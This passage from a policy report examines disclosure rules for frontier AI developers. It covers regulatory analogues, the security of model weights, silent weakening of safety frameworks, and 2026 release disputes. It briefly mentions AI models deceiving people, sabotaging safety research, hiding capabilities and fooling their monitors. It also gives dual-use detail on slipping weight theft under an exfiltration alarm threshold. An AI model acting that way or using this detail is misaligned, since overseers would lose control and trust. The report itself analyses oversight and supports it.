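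The count suggests that an authority able to refuse a plan can often get it changed without formally refusing it. But it is not a causal estimate. Some companies may have withdrawn a chemical for commercial reasons, and nobody knows how often companies decided not to propose a dangerous chemical because they expected an objection.

The system was weak at verification. The law didn't require a company to test a chemical before sending the notice, and only about 15 per cent of notices included health or safety test results. EPA scientists mostly predicted a new chemical's dangers from those of similar molecules. An AI authority would find this harder, because even the developer often can't predict a new model's abilities from those of the previous one.

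### The General Motors ignition switch

An authority can miss a danger even when it has the information and the power to act. After a series of fatal accidents involving Firestone tyres on Ford vehicles, Congress passed a law in 2000 that required carmakers to send regular early-warning data to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, a part of the Transportation Department that can order a recall. The data include claims about deaths and injuries, customers' complaints, warranty repairs and reports from the companies' own technicians. Unlike the other filings, they concern products already on the road.

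In several small General Motors (GM) cars, the ignition switch could slip out of position while the car was moving, which turned off the engine and disabled the airbags. GM recalled about 2.6 million cars in 2014, and its compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths. By the time of the recall, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had been receiving GM's early-warning data for about a decade. In 2007 GM had also sent the agency a report on a fatal crash, in which a state trooper named the switch as a possible reason the airbags had not inflated. Agency staff reviewed the report but didn't follow up this explanation. Later that year an agency panel considered investigating airbag failures in these cars but decided against it because it saw no clear trend in the data.

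The Transportation Department's inspector general examined the failure in an audit published in June 2015. The agency did not check whether carmakers' data were complete and accurate, and carmakers had considerable freedom in how they categorised problems. Some of the staff who interpreted the data had no training in statistics. A single employee first read all the consumers' complaints, about 330 a day, and set aside roughly nine in ten.

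GM was also at fault. It had known about problems with the switch for years and later admitted failing to disclose a deadly defect, so better staffing at the agency might not have been enough. We also can't tell from one case how often the agency missed such warnings. But the trooper's report was in the agency's files seven years before the recall, so a lack of information was not the obstacle, at least in 2007.

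### Power to stop, verification and staff

The table compares the cases on the three conditions that seem to matter most. Bennear's study and Wollmann's study of the 2001 change are natural experiments that support causal conclusions, with the reservations already given. Wollmann's dialysis study also has a comparison group, but its estimate of benefits depends on a model. The other evidence is only suggestive.

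| Filing | Power to stop | Verification | Staff to read the filings | Evidence of an effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental impact statement | None over the final choice; courts can demand a better statement | Opponents and courts can examine it | Agencies write and review their own | Court rulings only |
| Pollution-prevention plan | None | Factories estimate their own releases | Not studied | Larger falls in reported releases; causal if the states were otherwise alike |
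| Registration of a trial's main outcome | None | Readers can compare the registry with the article | Journals and other researchers | Fewer positive results; suggestive |
| Trial results | Daily fines, unused as of 2023 | Partial | Few warnings sent | Low compliance; no test of what fines would do |
| Merger notice | Authorities can go to court before the deal closes | Authorities can demand documents | Enough to investigate about one filing in ten | More mergers between competitors once exempt; causal |
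| New-chemical notice | EPA can restrict or prohibit | Little test data | Scientists review each notice | Action on about 11 per cent; suggestive |
| Vehicle early-warning data | Agency can order a recall | No routine checks | Too few, with too little training | One missed defect; suggestive |

The merger evidence is the strongest, but its scope is narrow. Congress removed the filing duty and left the power to block mergers in place, so the result shows only that an authority with such a power needs timely notice to use it. No study here examined the reverse, where a filing duty stays in place and the power to stop the planned action is added or removed. The argument for that power therefore rests on comparing mergers and chemicals with impact statements and trials, which differ in many other ways.

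The example of the $400 million release shows why the power should still matter. That developer was $350 million better off releasing its model to everyone than waiting. Now suppose that it must file its plan first and that a refusal would leave it no better off than waiting. Suppose also that the authority would certainly accept a staged release, worth $280 million to the developer. At a 20 per cent chance of refusal, asking for the full release is worth 80 per cent of $350 million, or $280 million, the same as the staged release. Any higher chance makes the staged release the better choice. At the FTC's refusal rate of nearly 90 per cent for the worst reported dialysis mergers, asking for the full release would be worth only about $35 million.

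If the developer could switch to a staged release as soon as the authority refused, it would lose much less by trying, though the public would still get the safer release. The calculation also assumes that the authority can recognise a dangerous plan. Merger officials have decades of cases and an agreed measure of market concentration, but nothing comparable exists yet for AI models. But an AI authority would receive far fewer filings than the 1,637 that merger officials received in 2020, so with enough qualified staff it could examine each one much more closely.

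Merger law combines a waiting period with the power to stop a merger, but existing AI rules provide only one or the other. The European scheme includes the power to stop but no waiting period, while the voluntary American scheme gives officials about as long as a merger waiting period but doesn't let them block anything.

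## Evidence on reporting how model weights are secured

Prior notice and a waiting period can work only while the developer controls when a model is released. A thief who copies the weights can run the model privately or post it for anyone to download before any authority can object. Disclosure can only influence what the company does before a theft, such as how well it guards the weights and whether it trains a dangerous model before it can protect that model.

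In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the research organisation RAND reported that the weights of at least one leading model, and perhaps a second, had leaked and could not be recovered. It cited leaks of Meta's LLaMA in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Neither leak required a sophisticated break-in. Meta had given LLaMA to approved outside researchers, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access.

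A stolen model is also cheap to use. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but estimates that a thief could generate a million words for under $7. Many of a model's safeguards are part of its weights, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that a thief could remove them and distribute the unrestricted version.

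### Why detail helps a thief

Publishing the details of a defence can weaken it, whereas publishing the result of a biology test doesn't make the model more dangerous. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic announced that it limits how fast data can flow out of the systems that hold its weights. Copying out a one-terabyte model would take about 17 minutes at a gigabyte per second but nearly 12 days at a megabyte per second, which gives the security team time to notice. Outsiders can learn from the announcement that the control exists. If an alarm went off at a megabyte per second and Anthropic also published that threshold, a thief could copy the file at half that speed over 23 days without setting it off.

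American state laws protect sensitive security details mainly by letting companies redact them. *California SB 53* (State of California, 2025) requires safety frameworks to cover "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights", but after redaction the public may learn little more than the kinds of measures in use.

None of the three state laws requires a company to send the unredacted text to the state. The confidential reports that developers send concern incidents and the risks of internal use, so state officials may know no more than the public about how the weights are secured. In Illinois, outside auditors will see the unredacted text, but the copy of the audit report that officials can request may have redactions, according to the engrossed bill published by the Illinois General Assembly.

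The European Union relies on confidential filing instead. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires a developer's Model Report to state the developer's security goal, list all its security measures and explain how they meet the goal. The report must also justify any departure from the measures listed in the Code, describe new measures planned for future models, and include available reports from independent security reviews, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. The AI Office receives the report unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions.

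Each signatory has to specify in its goal which attackers its defences should stop, including insiders. According to the security professionals' association ASIS, the Code's measures against insiders include background checks on people who could get access to unreleased weights, and training in spotting insider threats. The AI Office can therefore ask much better questions than a member of the public. But it also holds a file worth stealing, because the file describes every signatory's defences.

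### RAND's five security levels

A list of security measures is of little use to readers unless they know which attackers the measures would stop. RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry, and identified 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. It then defined five security levels based on the strongest attacker each should withstand.

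| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what RAND would expect |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login; records of who opened sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts | Weights kept only on servers; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and the company's own insiders | Staff use weights only through software that makes copying hard; two independent layers of defence |
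| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network; eight layers |

The security levels in RAND's report have become a common benchmark. The European Code names the report as a reference, and the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends that developers use it.

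A security level is much less exact than a temperature or a test score. RAND said its benchmarks were not a complete standard or a compliance regime. The experts largely agreed about the first two levels but disagreed sharply about the top two. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about whether a company must limit access to the weights to a few dozen people or fewer.

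RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5, and expected that doing so would require help from national security agencies. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), written with frontier laboratories and government partners, sets out requirements for that level. Some of these requirements are far from current practice, so the existence of the standard doesn't mean that anyone meets it.

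### What developers say about their own security

Developers' 2025 frameworks mostly describe the security a future model would need and seldom state the level the company has reached. Google DeepMind's framework uses RAND's levels, recommending roughly SL2 for a model that could substantially help someone make a weapon of mass destruction and SL4 for one that could fully automate AI research. These recommendations are for the whole industry, and Google doesn't say in the framework which level it meets. OpenAI uses its own categories, and its framework requires the company to halt development of a model in the highest risk category until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. xAI claimed that its security was good enough to stop a motivated thief without state backing, which would be close to SL3.

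Anthropic gave one of the fuller accounts. Its third security tier, ASL-3, covers attacks by criminal groups, corporate spies, employees and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. The company expects that it will later need a higher standard to prevent theft by states. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes these passages but gives Anthropic only 10 per cent on one criterion, because the policy sets no measurable threshold for its defences. The phrase "highly protected against most attackers" could mean that one attempt in ten succeeds, or one in a thousand.

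Outsiders can check which attackers a company claims to stop, how its framework has changed between versions, and whether it mentions an independent review. Researchers can also attack the public service. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues used only ordinary queries to recover one layer of each of two older OpenAI models for under $20. They told the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their services to make the attack harder.

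Outsiders can't see most of what matters, including how many copies of the weights exist, who can open them and whether the alarms work. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops. A company that allows this doesn't meet RAND's SL2, however advanced its other defences are.

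Partial disclosure is less useful for security than for test results. Readers can still learn something from a biology score if the company withholds its cyber score. But a thief needs only one way to reach the weights, so a truthful account of excellent encryption reveals little about the risk of theft if the company leaves out a forgotten backup copy of the weights.

### When a theft must be reported

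The same gap in knowledge would matter less if companies had to announce thefts, but the three state laws count a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury".

Suppose a thief copies a model in March and the developer notices within days. In September, someone uses the copy to attack a hospital's computers, and patients die. California's incident rule would not require the developer to tell officials about the theft until the developer discovered that the stolen model had played a part. It would then have 15 days to report. A theft that led to more than $1 billion in property damage might also have to be reported under the separate clause on catastrophic harm, but only after the damage occurred.

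New York's first version of the law was broader. According to the law firm Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, it covered the theft, accidental release or escape of model weights, and unauthorised access to them, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

Under a broad clause, officials might receive many trivial reports, since "unauthorised access" could cover an employee who opens the wrong folder. That is a reason to exclude minor breaches, but hardly the theft of a complete model. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that model theft should be reportable even if it causes no harm. They point out that if developers report only events with massive damage or deaths, officials will learn little they wouldn't have known anyway.

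Even a better clause would miss some thefts, because copying a file leaves the original in place and can go unnoticed. RAND notes that most advanced intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them, so an empty incident register is weak evidence that no weights have been stolen.

### Laws on notifying people of data breaches

The best evidence on security reporting comes from laws that make companies tell people when someone has stolen their personal data. California's took effect in 2003, and most other states followed over the next few years. Because states adopted these laws at different times, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti could compare changes in identity theft between states that had a law and states that didn't yet.

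*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011) used consumers' complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 to estimate that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1 per cent on average. An earlier version, with fewer years of data, had found no statistically significant effect. Complaints are also an imperfect measure, because a letter about a breach may prompt people to report a theft they would otherwise have ignored.

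The laws could work by pushing companies to improve their security to avoid sending embarrassing letters, or by giving people who received a letter time to cancel a card or freeze their credit before a thief used the data. The estimate combines both effects, and only the first applies well to AI, because nobody can cancel a stolen model. A warning could still help hospitals and software companies prepare for attacks, but preparing is much harder than replacing a card. If a reporting duty did cut the theft of weights by the same 6 per cent, a yearly risk of 10 per cent would fall to about 9.4 per cent.

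### Defence contractors who graded themselves

American defence contractors are a closer parallel because they had to protect secrets from foreign states and for years vouched for their own security. Since the end of 2017, contractors holding sensitive but unclassified military information have had to meet the 110 federal security requirements in NIST SP 800-171. RAND's SL3 includes the same requirements or an equivalent.

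In July 2019, the Defense Department's inspector general reported that a small group of contractors had weak passwords, missing multifactor login and known but unpatched software flaws. The contractors had already agreed to rules against these basic failures, but officials had not been verifying that contractors met the security requirements before awarding them contracts. The sample was too small to show how common the failures were.

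The department then made contractors score themselves on a scale from −203 to 110. MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, reported 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its score was actually −142, but it didn't correct the figure until June 2023, three months after it received a government subpoena. The Justice Department announced in 2025 that the company had paid $4.6 million to settle the case. The case shows how far a company's own score can be from an outsider's, even on a detailed official checklist. It doesn't show how many other scores were wrong, because it is known only because the company was caught. AI developers aren't yet all required to use a checklist of this kind.

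The department eventually responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which it began adding to contracts in November 2025. It relied mainly on self-assessments at first and scheduled wider use of outside assessors from November 2026. A contractor without a required certificate can't win the contract. It is too early to say whether the programme has reduced theft.

Outside auditors could also check a company's security without making the details public. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that auditors inspect confidential details, on the company's premises if necessary, and publish only their conclusions. They warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as systems change. They also consider the two strongest of their four audit levels infeasible for now, and only the strongest would let auditors rule out serious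 deception by the company.

### The 2023 rule for listed companies

Since December 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission has required listed companies to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. This could partly fill the gap in the state AI laws. If Alphabet or Meta lost the weights of a leading model and judged the loss material, it would have to tell investors even if nobody had been hurt.

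The commission also had to avoid helping attackers, so it lets companies leave out technical details if disclosing them would impede their response to an incident. Many early filings contained little information. The law firm Paul Hastings found in 2024 that fewer than a tenth of disclosures described the incident's material impact, and in May of that year a senior commission official asked companies to stop using the rule's heading for incidents they hadn't found to be material. In November 2023, before the rule took effect, a ransomware gang tried to exploit it by complaining to the commission that one of its victims, the software company MeridianLink, had failed to disclose the attack. This evidence doesn't show whether the rule has made companies more secure.

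### Effects on training and release

No duty to report on weight security is known to have delayed, changed or stopped a frontier training run or release. This is only weak evidence that such duties have no effect, because most are less than two years old and a company that postponed a run over poor security would have little reason to disclose it.

The nearest example is Anthropic's voluntary commitment to have its ASL-3 security in place for models above a certain level of danger. It announced that standard together with Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 and described more than 100 security controls, so the published promise probably encouraged real work. But eight days before the release, Anthropic had narrowed the promise to exclude theft by employees who had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights. Outsiders could see this change only because Anthropic publishes its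 policy, and they can't tell whether the old wording would have delayed the release.

A report made at release also comes too late to address much of the risk of theft. The weights exist from the first weeks of training, and a thief can still copy them if the company postpones the launch of a paid service. Companies can't close a large security gap quickly either, because RAND expects some of the measures for its highest security level to take years. To prevent a theft, an official would need to know before training began how dangerous the company expected the model to be and which attackers its defences could stop. Of the rules so far, only the revoked federal order required companies to report on both planned training and the protection of weights.

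## Systematic checks of what AI developers publish

Frontier developers write their own safety frameworks, so a duty to publish and follow one can constrain a release only if its text is specific and stays in force. Several groups of researchers have checked the published documents by splitting them into separate promises or items and scoring these by fixed rules. They found that most frameworks are vague, that companies loosen promises more often than they tighten them, and that companies' accounts of a revision leave out much of what changed.

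Checking what developers publish can show whether their disclosures are complete, specific and stable, for example whether a framework lacks a threshold. It can't show whether disclosure changed a release decision, because readers don't see the meetings where managers postpone launches. A company may also follow stricter rules than the ones it publishes, or break its published rules. According to The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, companies have tended not to keep promises that conflicted with a launch.

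### Counting unannounced changes

For *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version of twelve developers' safety frameworks, along with whatever each company published to explain its revisions. Seven of the companies had issued at least two versions. Across twelve revisions, Zhu traced 710 commitments, including those that companies added along the way.

A commitment is any statement that the company will, or may, do something. Zhu counts a change to a commitment as material if it alters the commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who must act, how binding it is, what the company will disclose, or what follows from a test result. Rewording a commitment without changing its force doesn't count.

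Zhu then asks whether someone who read only the company's account of the revision would learn of each material change. In its list of changes, Meta wrote that its rule for high-risk models had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", so Zhu codes that change as announced. Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and changed this to at least every twelve. It listed the change as "adjusting the update cadence" without saying whether the discussions would become more or less frequent, so Zhu codes it as partly announced. OpenAI had committed to continue enabling outside researchers and governments to test its models, but the next version kept only an optional clause on outside evaluation. OpenAI didn't mention this in any of the twelve items on its list, so Zhu codes the change as silent.

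The silent revision rate has a strict and a lenient form:

- strict rate = (silent changes + partly announced changes) / all material changes
- lenient rate = silent changes / all material changes

When Anthropic revised version 3.0 to 3.1 in April 2026, for example, it published a redline, a marked-up copy showing every edit, so the strict and lenient rates are both zero. To see what readers would have learned without the redline, Zhu also calculated the rates from the two written summaries alone. Of 61 commitments, five had changed materially. The summaries announced three of these changes and omitted one, on which internal models need a risk report. They mentioned the subject of the other, how the company uses internal feedback on its risk reports, but not the direction of the change. The strict rate counts both of these last two changes and is 40 per cent (2/5), while the lenient rate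 counts only the omitted one and is 20 per cent (1/5).

The table covers the eight traced revisions for which the company published an account of the changes but no redline. The last column leaves out newly added commitments.

| Revision | Date | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate | Share of changed commitments weakened or removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | October 2024 | 79 | 56% | 15% | 82% |
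| OpenAI Beta to 2 | April 2025 | 42 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | September 2025 | 32 | 75% | 41% | 74% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 version | February 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% | 69% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | February 2026 | 86 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | April 2026 | 81 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | April 2026 | 27 | 48% | 11% | 38% |
| Naver 2024 version to 2.0 | July 2026 | 24 | 71% | 25% | 73% |

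Across these revisions, companies announced about a third of the material changes clearly, hinted at another third and left out the rest. Under the strict reading, 64 per cent of the changes were silent (95 per cent range: 59 to 69), compared with 30 per cent under the lenient one. These rates exclude the 88 material changes in the other four traced revisions, all by xAI, because the company published no account of any of those revisions.

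A longer explanation didn't necessarily help. Anthropic used more than 14,000 words to explain version 3.0 but did not clearly announce 58 of the 86 material changes. Accounts with more separate items tended to have lower strict rates, though eight revisions are too few to establish this. Zhu proposes that the law require companies to list each material change and its direction. California currently requires only a justification. The European Code of Practice requires an explanation of how and why the framework changed, but a company can satisfy this with a general summary.

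### Weaker promises, often announced

Across all twelve revisions, 75 per cent of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. The share stays between 67 and 78 per cent when any one company is left out. Zhu counted a commitment as weakened if it became stricter in one respect and looser in another, but the share is 70 per cent without those cases.

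Weakenings make up three-quarters of the changes only when added commitments are excluded. Companies added 173 commitments, including 57 in Meta's 2026 revision. Counting these as changes lowers the share of weakenings to slightly less than half. The count also treats every commitment as equally important, so dropping a promise to withhold a dangerous model counts the same as holding a review less often.

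Some of the weakened commitments directly concern release. Anthropic's first framework committed the company to pause training or delay deployment whenever its safety measures fell behind. In 2024 it replaced this with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", and Zhu found no mention of the change in Anthropic's account of its revisions. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold for AI-assisted research as progress substantially faster than in 2020–2024, such as twice as fast. It later removed the figure and the dates, but described the thresholds as "sharpened" in its announcement.

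Anthropic openly explained its 2026 decision to drop its unilateral commitment to pause, and Meta announced that it would no longer rule out releasing high-risk models. Meta's new rule allows it to deploy such a model if validated safeguards reduce the risk to moderate. A list of every material change would make these decisions easier to notice, but it wouldn't prevent companies from making them.

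Under the strict reading, companies made 70 per cent of weakenings silently, compared with 52 per cent of strengthenings. Under the lenient reading, the figures were 33 and 30 per cent. Companies therefore seem to have described weakenings more vaguely than strengthenings, but they were hardly more likely to leave them out altogether.

### How reliable the coding is

No person besides Zhu coded the changes independently. Claude models helped with the first round and did all the repeat coding. Their developer, Anthropic, is one of the companies in the study. Zhu also wrote the coding rules and settled the disputed cases, so agreement among the models mainly shows that they could apply the rules consistently.

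Zhu measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Three repeat coding runs agreed closely on whether a change was material, scoring 0.92 to 0.94. Two other Claude models then coded a sample of 50 commitments. They agreed with Zhu's codes at only about 0.6 on whether a change was announced, partly announced or silent, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions.

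Nearly all these disagreements were about whether a change was announced or only partly announced. The gap between weakenings and strengthenings depends on that distinction, so it is the least reliable of the main findings. The strict rate is more reliable, because it was 52 and 55 per cent under the two models' codes for the sample and 58 per cent under Zhu's.

The lenient rate fell from 53 to 30 per cent after Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, mainly because many changes were reclassified from silent to partly announced. The rates also depend on how changes are counted. If all the changes in one section of a framework count as a single change, the strict rate is 49 per cent and the lenient rate 20 per cent. Nobody has measured the same thing in another industry, so it is unclear whether these rates are unusually high.

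Anyone with both versions of a document can find a silent change by comparing them, but readers don't always have both. Anthropic has withdrawn three earlier versions of the separate document it wrote for legal compliance. Companies also replaced nine framework files without giving them a new version number. Most of the differences were trivial, but Meta's replacement no longer covered models that merely matched the most advanced ones.

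### How specific the frameworks are

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025), METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, counted how many of the same twelve companies' frameworks included particular elements. Nine included conditions for halting deployment and eight included conditions for halting development, but the count doesn't distinguish firm conditions from loose ones.

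Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies risk management, tried to measure that difference. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, they scored each framework from 0 to 100 per cent on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company that wrote "we will" scored higher than one that wrote "we may consider". Anthropic scored highest, with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33. Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, with 8, and the median was 18.

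These scores are low, but the standard is deliberately demanding. It may be fairer to compare each company with what other AI companies have already promised. A company that copied the best-scoring existing provision on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median.

The frameworks were weakest in the areas that matter most for enforcement. No company scored 25 per cent or more on defining how much risk it would accept, and most used phrases such as "as appropriate" for major decisions like pausing development. It was often unclear who could make the final decision or veto a release. Stelling and colleagues conclude that outsiders would struggle to predict what a company will do under its framework, or to tell afterwards whether it kept its commitments.

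The scores measure whether a commitment is present, not whether it is a good one, so a company could earn points for a precise threshold that is set too high to catch a dangerous model. Rankings also depend on which documents the assessors read. Meta scored 21 per cent here and Google DeepMind 20, while the website AI Lab Watch, which also considers other safety practices, gave Meta 5 and Google DeepMind 20. SaferAI had helped G42, an Emirati company, write its framework, which came third. Several of the scored texts are now out of date, including Anthropic's, which the company replaced in February 2026.

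### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Frameworks describe what a company intends to do and contain little about the models it has already built. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their main models, including training data, energy use, safety tests and effects on society. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025.

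Changes in method may explain much of this rise and fall. In 2024 companies submitted their own reports for the first time, and many used them to publish new information. In 2025 the researchers revised the indicators and, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), made several harder to satisfy. They also added four companies, including xAI and Midjourney, which tied for the lowest score of 14. For six companies, the researchers compiled the information themselves.

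Some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published the computing power, energy use and emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, a much larger drop than Anthropic's 5 points or Amazon's 2 under the same new rules. To get around the changing criteria, *What Carries Forward?* (2026) applies 24 of the 2025 indicators to 41 entries from 17 model families, so that readers can compare successive releases by the same standard.

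The index also shows that companies disclose least about training data, computing power, and how people use their models. Without figures for computing power, outsiders often can't check whether a model is above a legal threshold. Companies publish more about safety tests, but usually too little for anyone to repeat them. None adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with the tests, which matters because a model trained on the questions will look more capable than it is.

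IBM scored 95, which suggests that companies can publish most of this information. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid the lowest ranks but gain little from reaching the highest. If so, customers aren't treating missing information as bad news, and the unravelling that economists describe stops well short of full disclosure.

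### A proposal on internal use

None of these studies can reveal much about models that a company uses only internally. California's law doesn't specify which facts about internal use companies must include in their confidential summaries to the state. In April 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed questions to fill this gap. The questions would cover any model that does sensitive work inside the company, such as AI research or producing training data, even if customers can use it too.

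Several of the questions call for definite answers:

- What share of the computing power for running models internally goes to these models?
- Do they usually work without human direction for seconds, minutes, hours or days?
- What proportion of changes to the training process does a human expert review?
- Has anyone tested whether the model can consistently fool the systems that monitor it?
- Roughly how many employees have access?

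If a company reported that experts reviewed 90 per cent of changes in one quarter and 40 per cent in the next, an official would know to ask why. The official would miss the drop if the company said only that oversight remained "appropriate". Companies would also report scores on tests of AI research and programming ability after each major update or every 90 days, whichever came first.

The main objection is again that disclosure could make competitors speed up, for example by revealing a sudden shift of computing power to internal research. Charnock and colleagues would therefore publish only summaries and give the details to regulators or outside assessors in confidence. Their standard programming and research tests may also become less useful, because the best models are approaching the maximum scores.

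They argue that outside scrutiny would improve safety as well as inform officials. In one of their examples, David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. Because Rein found them by testing, the example supports giving experts access to the systems more than it supports written disclosure. Nobody has yet studied whether answering such questions leads a company to use its internal models more cautiously.

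### Before and after the 2026 laws

California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, which allows a rough before-and-after comparison. Under the strict reading, 60 per cent of material changes were silent in the three revisions that Zhu dates before then, and 67 per cent in the five afterwards. Across all twelve revisions, the share of changed commitments that companies weakened fell from 78 to 72 per cent. There are too few revisions to conclude much from either difference, and the two companies with revisions in both periods moved in opposite directions. Google DeepMind's share of silent changes under the strict reading fell from 75 to 48 per cent, while Anthropic's rose from 56 to 67 per cent.

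Zhu also found no published account of xAI's June 2026 revision, which contained 44 material changes. By then, California required a justification for any "material modification" to a framework. However, the statute doesn't define that term, and Zhu applies a separate definition to individual commitments, so the lack of a published account doesn't establish a breach.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, asked seven experts to grade nine companies for its *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Since the previous winter, Meta's overall grade had risen from D to D+, while OpenAI's had fallen from C+ to C and xAI's from D to F. Anthropic stayed at C+ and Google DeepMind at C. Among the three Chinese companies, two grades fell and one stayed the same. These grades give no sign that the American companies improved because of the new state laws.

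The grades are a poor measure of disclosure alone because they also cover military work, performance on safety tests, whether a company answered the institute's survey, and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence for now. The institute has added two indicators and a new expert since the winter edition. It can't verify what companies report.

Its findings on frameworks are more informative. As American and European deadlines approached, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks. But the first four also weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a dangerous threshold, and some made a pause depend on what competitors do. A few months earlier, METR had listed all four among the companies with conditions for halting both deployment and development.

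This is what one would expect if legal duties encouraged companies to write more but promise less. It isn't good evidence that the laws caused the change, because competition also intensified and companies were already loosening commitments before 2026, according to Zhu's figures. Wan and colleagues found that signatories of the European Code scored slightly higher than other companies on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, but more open companies may have been more willing to sign.

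To find out whether disclosure changed a release, researchers would need records that companies don't normally publish. They would have to compare what the company eventually did with the launch date, intended users and safeguards it had planned before staff began preparing the public report. A regulator or auditor could collect this information in confidence for every frontier model, including models never released to the public.

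## Case reports: release decisions in 2026

Outsiders can compare dates, test results and company explanations for several models released in 2026. OpenAI released two models that it had rated as dangerous for cybersecurity. Anthropic kept one from the general public because of the model's cyber capabilities. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, trained one to reduce its knowledge of cyberattacks and then published its weights. California's disclosure law was in force throughout. Anthropic and OpenAI each held a model back for a time, but neither gave the law as its reason. The formal complaints about OpenAI's releases came when people were already using the models.

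### What a case report can establish

A case report describes one decision closely, without a comparison group. It can show that a sweeping claim is false. For example, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September after publicly giving it the highest danger rating, so it is not true that a company would never release a model with that rating. A case report can also establish the order of events. A complaint made a week after a launch did not influence it, though fear of such a complaint might have.

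The public record can't show what a developer would have done without the law. Suppose a developer publishes a system card in April, as the law requires, but doesn't release the model to the public until June. The law caused a two-month delay if the developer would otherwise have released the model in April, but no delay if it would have waited until June anyway. The record is the same in both cases, so a delay alone is not evidence that disclosure worked.

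The known cases are also unrepresentative. A company that drops a model to avoid publishing its test results has no reason to say so, so the greatest successes of a disclosure law could go unrecorded. Companies announce restraint when they want credit for it, and they can choose how to explain it. It is easier to believe that disclosure affected a decision if a published rule required the restraint and the company cites that rule.

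### GPT-5.3-Codex: a disputed sentence

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, together with its system card in early February 2026, about five weeks after California's law took effect. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said it was the first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's scheme for rating dangerous capabilities and matching safeguards to them.

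Within days the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had violated its own framework and therefore the law. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework called for special safeguards on models with high cyber risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project saw no sign that OpenAI had these safeguards in place at launch. OpenAI denied any breach, saying that the safeguards were necessary only if high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said the system card had clarified it.

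Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, replied that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. That would have been easy, since California lets a company change its framework at any time. OpenAI instead explained what its promise meant in the same document where it reported keeping it.

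Even under OpenAI's reading of the framework, someone had to judge how autonomous the model was. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this. It relied on substitute tests and its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. If the framework had named a test and a score, OpenAI and the Midas Project would have had much less to dispute.

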